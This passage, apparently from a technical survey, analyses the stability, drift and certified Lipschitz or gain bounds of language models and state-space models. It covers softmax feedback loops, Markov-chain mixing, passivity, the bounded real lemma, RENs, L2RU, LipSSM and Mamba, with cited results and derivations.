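where $L$ measures how differently the two tokens rank their possible successors, and $b$ is a preference they share. With $b = 0$ and $L$ above 2, a small majority grows until one token dominates. Below 2, every mixture approaches an equal one.

In 50-step runs of Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B on 1,000 test items, $L$ was mostly above 2. Scaling $L$ down with a temperature made the loop contract at about the predicted value. However, contraction also makes 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures indistinguishable, so a loop that a certificate proves stable loses the information the mixture was meant to carry.

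Other designs feed hidden states back into the model. *Parcae* (2026) repeats a group of layers and keeps the linear part of this feedback stable using a diagonal matrix with negative entries, but this matrix alone does not bound the gain of the transformer layers in the loop.

### Following probabilities instead of texts

The other repair keeps the tokens and follows the probability of every possible window. At positive temperature, the next window depends only on the current one and a random draw, so the windows form a finite Markov chain. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that this chain has a unique stationary distribution, which it approaches from every prompt. Their bound on the remaining difference after $t$ steps is

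$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor t/n\rfloor - 1} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in $n$ steps.

If the output logits, after division by the temperature, lie in $[-c, c]$, every token has probability at least $e^{-2c}/|\mathcal V|$ for a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$. This gives $\varepsilon \ge (e^{-2c}/|\mathcal V|)^n$. Pairing two runs gives a better rate that does not depend on the vocabulary. Each next-token distribution contains a uniform part of total weight $e^{-2c}$, so with that probability both runs can draw the same token whatever their contexts are. After $n$ such draws in a row, their windows are identical and the runs stay together. The total variation distance between their window distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is therefore at most

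$$\big(1 - e^{-2cn}\big)^{\lfloor t/n\rfloor} .$$

| Logit limit $c$ | Window $n$ | Guaranteed probability of merging within one window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 100 | $10^{-87}$ |
| 10 | 100 | $10^{-869}$ |
| 10 | 4,096 | $10^{-35{,}577}$ |

The guarantee is not useful in practice for a realistic window. For the probability to reach one half within one window of 4,096 tokens, $c$ would have to be below 0.0001, which makes all tokens almost equally likely. Zekri and colleagues could compute the chain directly for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. The chain converged in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2, but not within a million steps at temperature 0.2.

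Even the qualitative result depends on the sampler. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats $n$-gram models, which predict from a fixed number of preceding tokens, as the same kind of chain, and assumes that every context can eventually lead to every other. Softmax with finite logits guarantees this, but common samplers that discard unlikely tokens don't, and without that guarantee the chain can have several separate long-run behaviors.

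A less pessimistic approach measures how much each token influences the others. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) studies a process that repeatedly picks a random position in a text of $n$ tokens and redraws the token there given the rest. If the total influence on any position is below 1, the process loses its dependence on the starting text in about $n\log n$ steps. At low temperature, this can take exponentially long.

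The same idea works for text generation. Let $a_k$ be the largest total variation change in the next-token distribution that replacing the token $k$ places back can cause, and let $\alpha$ be the sum of all $a_k$. If the draws in two runs are paired to agree as often as possible, the probability that the runs differ at one step is at most the sum over $k$ of $a_k$ times the probability that they differed $k$ steps earlier. If $\alpha < 1$, summing over all later steps shows that one changed token causes at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ further differences on average, so this loop of discrete tokens has a finite gain.

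Useful language models are unlikely to satisfy this condition. After "Los", the next word is often "Angeles", and after "San" it is often "Francisco", so the previous token alone can have an influence close to 1. Fast mixing would also be undesirable. The stationary distribution does not depend on the prompt, so if the chain reached it quickly, the prompt would soon stop affecting the output.

### Learning in games

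Softmax does support a useful feedback analysis in the theory of learning in games, based on passivity. A system is passive if the product of its input and output, added up over time, never falls below some fixed number. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025) uses the fact that two passive systems connected in negative feedback form a stable loop, whatever their gains.

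Take the running-total rule of Abdelraouf and Shamma again, in which the scores follow $\dot z = u$ for payoffs $u$, and $p = \text{softmax}(z)$. To compare the player with a fixed strategy $q$, let

$$V(z) = F(z) - q^\top z, \qquad \dot V = (p - q)^\top u ,$$

where $F$ is log-sum-exp. $V$ is never negative, because $F(z)$ is at least the largest score and $q^\top z$ is an average of the scores. Starting from $z = 0$, the fixed strategy can therefore never earn more than $V(0) = \log n$ in excess of the player's total payoff, where $n$ is now the number of actions. For 1,000 actions this is 6.9, however long the game lasts and whatever the payoffs are.

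With this guarantee, the rule earns an average reward of at least 0.5 in the long run when one action gives a reward of $\sin t$ and the other always gives 0.5. Three other learning rules without the guarantee earned averages of 0.374, 0.453 and 0.467. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) applies the passivity of softmax to games with several players.

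In these loops, the probabilities themselves return as input, and the convergence proofs assume games with negative feedback. In a language model, the path from a token back to the logits runs through the whole transformer, which doesn't guarantee negative feedback. Backour's measurements mostly show positive feedback, in which each token makes its own successor more likely. Even negative feedback can fail to converge when the steps are discrete. With $b = 0$ and $L = -4$, the feedback in the two-token mixture is negative, but $u$ ends up alternating between about 0.96 and $-0.96$ because each correction arrives one step late and is too large.

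### Which property to certify

Insensitivity to a prompt change is worth certifying only when the change should not affect the text, as with rounding errors or a slightly shifted embedding. Replacing "increase" with "decrease" in an instruction should change the text. The certificate for one continuation allows for this because it covers only a small neighborhood of a given prompt.

When drift is bounded, the text can vary, but the model's behavior can move only a limited distance from a reference. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions of smaller models and GPT-4.1 over conversations of about ten turns. The divergence leveled off instead of growing steadily. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated resting level was 20.4, and reminders of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6.

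The evidence for a force that pulls the conversation back is weak. Dongre and colleagues infer it because high divergence tends to fall on the next turn, but independent random numbers around a fixed average show the same tendency. Bounding the divergence is also trivial unless the bound is small, because two models with logits in $[-c, c]$ always have a divergence of at most $4c$.

Returning to a set of acceptable states seems the most useful of the three properties, and Tarraf and colleagues' definition of gain can express it. If each harmful disturbance and each unacceptable output counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a finite gain $\gamma$ means that the number of unacceptable outputs is at most $\gamma$ times the number of harmful disturbances, plus a constant. All acceptable texts count equally, so the generator can still respond to its prompt.

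Some evidence suggests that loops through language models return to a limited set of texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), several models paraphrased a text 15 times in succession and settled into short cycles of recurring versions. Changing the prompt or the model along the way disturbed these cycles only slightly. However, the texts in such a cycle may not be acceptable.

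With random sampling, the definition must also allow for rare failures. If every token always has at least some fixed positive probability, every finite string eventually appears, including unacceptable ones. A probabilistic version would show that, in every context, the probability of leaving the acceptable set in one step is at most $a$ and the probability of returning to it is at least $r$. The long-run share of unacceptable steps is then at most $a/(a+r)$, or about 1% for $a = 0.001$ and $r = 0.1$. Proving such bounds for every context is again a worst-case problem for the whole transformer. If a program can check acceptability token by token, a filter can enforce the property by removing unacceptable tokens before sampling, without analyzing the network.

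## State-space and linear recurrent models with bounded gain

A recurrent model reads one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. If the state follows a linear rule, one matrix inequality bounds the model's gain for inputs of any length. For attention, the matrix inequality grows with the context length.

### The bounded real lemma

A state-space model is a stack of layers, each with a linear recurrence followed by a nonlinearity. The recurrence reads

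$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + Du_t, \qquad x_0 = 0 .$$

Its gain is the largest ratio of output length to input length, where the length of a signal is the square root of its squared entries summed over all steps. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, build on a standard result called the bounded real lemma. It states that the gain has the bound $\gamma$ if and only if some positive definite matrix $P$ satisfies

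$$\begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} P & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{bmatrix} \prec \begin{bmatrix} P & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma^2 I \end{bmatrix} .$$

To see why the inequality implies the bound, multiply each side from the left and the right by the vector $(x_t, u_t)$. Rearranged, this gives

$$x_{t+1}^\top Px_{t+1} - x_t^\top Px_t + \|y_t\|^2 - \gamma^2\|u_t\|^2 \le 0 .$$

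The terms with $P$ cancel when summed over time, except for the last, which is nonnegative, so $\sum_t\|y_t\|^2 \le \gamma^2\sum_t\|u_t\|^2$. The difference between two runs obeys the same linear equations, so $\gamma$ is also a Lipschitz constant.

For a single state with $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t$, $y_t = cx_t$ and $|a| < 1$, the inequality (allowing equality) reduces to

$$\gamma^2 \ge b^2p + \frac{a^2b^2p^2}{(1-a^2)p - c^2} .$$

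The right side is smallest at $p = c^2/(1-|a|)$, which gives the gain

$$\gamma = \frac{|bc|}{1-|a|} .$$

A constant input, or one with alternating signs if $a$ is negative, comes arbitrarily close to this gain as its length grows. With $b = c = 1$, the gain is 10 for $a = 0.9$ and 1,000 for $a = 0.999$, so a state that decays more slowly has a larger gain.

An elementwise activation adds one row per unit to the inequality, with a diagonal multiplier as in LipSDP. For a layer with 1,024 states and width 1,024, the matrix then has 3,072 rows, regardless of sequence length.

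### Models that satisfy the bound by construction

Solving a matrix inequality at every training step would be slow, and a model checked only after training could fail to satisfy it. Several designs therefore compute the weights from unconstrained parameters in a way that always satisfies the inequality, so ordinary gradient descent can train the model.

A single number shows the trick. To guarantee $|a| < 1$, take any 2-by-2 matrix $X$, form $H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ with a small $\varepsilon > 0$, and set

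$$a = \frac{2h_{21}}{h_{11} + h_{22}} .$$

$H$ is positive definite for every $X$, so $h_{21}^2 < h_{11}h_{22}$. The average of $h_{11}$ and $h_{22}$ is at least $\sqrt{h_{11}h_{22}}$, and therefore $|a| < 1$.

**Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs).** Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, put the activations inside the recurrence:

$$x_{t+1} = b_x + Ax_t + B_2u_t + B_1w_t, \qquad w_t = \sigma(b_v + D_{12}u_t + C_1x_t + D_{11}w_t) .$$

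The vector $w_t$ appears on both sides of its equation, so the model has to solve for it at each step. In return, the model class includes ordinary multi-layer networks as special cases. To state when a REN is contracting, write $A = E^{-1}F$ and $B_1 = E^{-1}G$. The condition in the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) is then

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & -F & -G \\ -F^\top & P & -C_1^\top\Lambda \\ -G^\top & -\Lambda C_1 & 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 ,$$

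where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ is the multiplier. As in the scalar case, one starts from a positive definite matrix and reads the weights off its blocks. A larger inequality also enforces a Lipschitz bound or another incremental IQC.

The integral quadratic constraint (IQC) normally has to be fixed before training, which also fixes the balance between how fast the system forgets and how much gain the network may have. Virdis and colleagues learn the multipliers, so this balance is set during training.

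Solving for $w_t$ makes RENs slow on GPUs. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets $D_{11}$ to zero and replaces the activation with any feedforward network that has Lipschitz constant 1. The loop is contracting if the linear part's gain from the network's output back to its input is below 1. On five tasks, including system identification, control and pixel-by-pixel image classification, inference was 14 to 46 times faster than with RENs of similar size. Accuracy was similar overall, slightly worse on two tasks and better on one. The tested models were constrained to be contracting but not to satisfy a Lipschitz bound.

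**L2-bounded state-space models.** In L2RU, each layer applies a linear recurrence with gain at most $\gamma_i$, then a nonlinearity with Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$, and adds the result to its input. L2RU divides its last matrix by $\prod_i(1 + \gamma_i\zeta_i)$ and by the norms of the first and last matrices, then multiplies it by the desired bound. The model therefore meets the bound for almost every parameter setting, but $1 + \gamma_i\zeta_i$ is still a loose bound on the gain of each residual layer. With 24 layers and $\gamma_i\zeta_i = 1$, the product alone shrinks the last matrix by a factor of $2^{24}$.

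Massai and colleagues offer two versions of the recurrence. The dense version can represent almost every linear system that meets the gain bound and has equal numbers of inputs, states and outputs. The diagonal version cannot represent some of these systems, but it can process a sequence in parallel. In a test with a linear system of gain 3, the dense version reached the true gain once the prescribed limit was somewhat above 3, while the diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even at a limit of 12. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses the diagonal version for controllers because it takes less computation to simulate and is easier to initialize with a long memory.

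**LipSSM.** Instead of multiplying the bounds of the layers, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, pass a matrix from each layer to the next, like the matrices $X_k$ in the certificate for residual networks. They build the weights from the Cayley transform,

$$M = (I + K + Y)^{-1}(I - K - Y),$$

which has norm at most 1 whenever $K^\top = -K$ and $Y$ has no negative eigenvalues. With the bound set to 1, a search over inputs and weights found networks of up to eight layers with a gain above 0.99. The design can therefore use nearly the whole gain it is allowed, but this does not make the bound tight for every trained network.

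Their test system is the scalar example with a $\tanh$ at the output, $x_t = ax_{t-1} + u_t$ and $y_t = \tanh(x_t)$. For $a = 0.9$, the trained LipSSM had a measured gain of 6.0, below the bound of 10. They compare LipSSM with LipKernel, a convolutional network that has a similar certificate but uses only a fixed window of past inputs. The other task in the table, Cascaded Tanks, is to predict the fluid level in a system of two tanks that can overflow.

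| Model | Task | Parameters | Test or validation error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2RU, dense | Cascaded Tanks | 1,358 | 0.316 | 83 seconds |
| L2RU, diagonal | Cascaded Tanks | 1,385 | 0.430 | 13 seconds |
| LipSSM | $\tanh$ system, $a = 0.9$ | 50 | 0.003 | about 100 minutes |
| LipKernel, best of three | $\tanh$ system, $a = 0.9$ | 94 | 0.430 | about 10 minutes |

The errors are root mean squares for the tanks and normalized mean squares for the $\tanh$ system, so they are comparable only within a task. The L2RU results would rank about 6th and 16th on the public leaderboard for Cascaded Tanks, so the certified models are competitive there. But neither this paper nor those on R2DN and LipSSM train the same model without its constraint, so the loss of accuracy from the guarantee is unknown.

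The tank models also use gated linear units (GLUs) as their nonlinearity. A sigmoid gate cannot increase the norm of the signal it multiplies, so the gain from zero can stay finite. But the L2RU theorem assumes a global Lipschitz constant, which a standard GLU does not have.

### Selective models bring the products back

A linear recurrence with fixed matrices processes every token the same way. Mamba, a selective state-space model, computes its matrices from the current input, so what it stores and ignores can depend on that input. The blog post *Understanding Mamba and selective state-space models as bilinear control systems* writes Mamba as a recurrence with products of state and input and products of inputs with each other. Because of these products, *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives only a local Lipschitz bound.

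Some stability results survive, partly because Mamba's state matrices are diagonal. In general, switching between stable matrices can make a state grow without limit, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*. For example,

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

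each send every state to zero within two steps, but alternating between them can quadruple the state every two steps. Diagonal matrices with entries below 1 in size cannot do this, because every coordinate shrinks at every step. For general selective models, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, require a single matrix inequality that guarantees the same rate of decay for every value the gates can take.

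*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that Mamba's maximal Lyapunov exponent is never positive. This exponent is the long-run average rate at which small differences grow, so differences in Mamba's state do not grow exponentially. The paper also reports how accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, changes at lower numerical precision. With two 16-bit formats, accuracy changed by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points for Mamba, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text.

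A system with a nonpositive exponent can have a large or even infinite gain. The running total $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ has exponent zero, but a nonzero constant input makes it grow without bound. The proof also holds the input-dependent matrices at their nominal values, as Humphries and Midgley (2026) point out in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*. It therefore ignores the effect of a changed input on the gates. Even a model that retains nothing after one step can multiply the current input by itself, and $u^2$ has no global Lipschitz constant.

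### A bound for one selective cell

With bounded inputs, a gain bound for a selective recurrence is possible at every length. Humphries and Midgley analyze a single state value of a Mamba layer, which they write as a weighted average:

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,c_t, \qquad g_t = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau_t} .$$

The target $c_t$ and the timescale $\tau_t > 0$ are computed from the input, and the decay rate $\lambda > 0$ is fixed. If the state starts in $[-M, M]$ and every target lies in that interval, the state stays there.

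Now compare this with a second run, marked by primes, that starts from the same state. Subtracting the two updates gives

$$h_t - h_t' = (1 - g_t)(h_{t-1} - h_{t-1}') + g_t(c_t - c_t') + (g_t' - g_t)(h_{t-1}' - c_t') .$$

The last term comes from the change in the gate. Cao and colleagues bound it through the difference between the timescales, which gives an error at every step and a total that grows linearly with length. Humphries and Midgley use the ratio of the timescales instead. If they differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$, then $|g_t' - g_t| \le (e^\rho - 1)g_t$, so the error shrinks along with the input weight $g_t$. With $\eta$ for the largest change in the targets,

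$$|h_t - h_t'| \le (1 - g_t)\,|h_{t-1} - h_{t-1}'| + g_tE, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1) .$$

The right side is a weighted average of the previous gap and $E$, so the gap never exceeds $E$. For $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.1$, $E$ is 0.21. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap approaches 0.10, so the bound is within a factor of about two of the best possible. The released Mamba code uses a slightly different update, and the bound for that update also requires an upper limit on the timescale.

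The certificate for a whole block is far looser. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models of width 64, each with two Mamba blocks, on one day of stock-market order data. Normalization before each block limits the signals, so they could compute a bound that holds for every input. The bound allows a block's output to change 6 to 19 million times as much as its normalized input. Gradient-based attacks found changes 300,000 to 3.2 million times smaller than the bound allows.

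The gate and the output matrix contribute most of the looseness, followed by the recurrence and the product that reads out the state. For small enough perturbations around given inputs, a bound that uses the actual signals was at most 12.7 times the largest change that attacks found. As with attention, most of the looseness comes from covering every combination of signals that could enter the products. The block certificates also leave out the normalization. In the model with a bounded timescale, the normalization's largest gain was 3.9 at real inputs but about 653 at a constant input.

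### Forgetting and recall

Recall over a long context conflicts with a small gain most directly in the scalar recurrence. If its gain is $\gamma$, an input of size 1 changes the output $k$ steps later by

$$\gamma\,(1 - |a|)\,|a|^{k-1} ,$$

which is at most about $\gamma/(ek)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. For $\gamma = 1$ and $k = 1{,}000$, less than 0.04% of the original signal remains.

A larger state avoids this loss when the delay is fixed. A chain of 1,000 states that shifts each input by one position per step reproduces it exactly 1,000 steps later, with a gain of 1. But recall in language depends on content, since a later question determines which earlier token matters.

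Suppose a model can output the first word of a text whenever it is queried. Consider two texts that differ only in that word, with embeddings a distance $\delta$ apart, and repeat the same query $T$ times in each. If each answer differs by $\delta$ between the two texts, the output sequences differ by $\sqrt T\,\delta$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. A gain bound of 10 therefore allows at most 100 such answers, and no finite bound allows an unlimited number. The same square root appears in the bounds for attention, where many tokens can attend to one.

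The conflict disappears if one measures only the largest change at any step. A selective cell can store a value and then set its timescale close to zero, which preserves the value almost indefinitely. Humphries and Midgley's bound still holds because it limits the gap at each step, not the sum over steps. The L2-bounded designs rule out this kind of permanent memory.

The size of the state also limits how much information it can hold. One block in their models stores 2,048 state values. At 16 bits each, these can hold at most about 2,100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, whereas an attention layer's stored keys and values grow with the text.

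Benchmarks show that selective models can recall information over short contexts. On a RULER test that hides a fact in filler text, Mamba models with 2.7 and 2.8 billion parameters find the fact every time at 1,024 tokens. Halloran and colleagues measured how much worked examples in the prompt improve accuracy. Before instruction tuning, Mamba improved 38% as much as comparable Pythia transformers, and its successor Mamba-2 improved 82% as much. After tuning, the figures were 81% and 132%. Using examples is different from recalling exact text, and these models are small and old. None has a prescribed gain bound, so the results do not show that a model with a small certified gain could do as well.

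### Hybrids and language-model scale

Hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones and keep a few for recall, which can slow the growth of a certified bound with context length. At 1,000 tokens, the $\sqrt n$ factors from three attention layers multiply the bound by about 32,000, compared with $10^{36}$ for 24 layers. This assumes that the gain of the recurrent layers does not depend on length, which is true of layers with fixed matrices. According to Halloran and colleagues, models with fixed matrices remained worse at language than transformers of similar size, even with some attention layers added. Selective layers narrow that gap, but their gain over a whole sequence can again grow like $\sqrt n$.

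The attention layers that remain in a hybrid model also need bounded inputs and constraints for their products, so a single inequality of fixed size is no longer enough. When any of these models generates text, it still feeds tokens back as input through a sampler, which has no finite gain.

There is little evidence so far on state-space models with certified gain bounds at language-model scale. Barbara and colleagues write that these models "are yet to be tested at scale", and Yoshino and colleagues leave larger sequence tasks to future work. Humphries and Midgley do not certify a released language model, and their theorem does not cover the complex-valued states of Mamba-3. The certified recurrent models in these papers are thus much smaller than the 145-million-parameter transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained with Lipschitz bounds, although a linear recurrence is easier to certify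 than attention.
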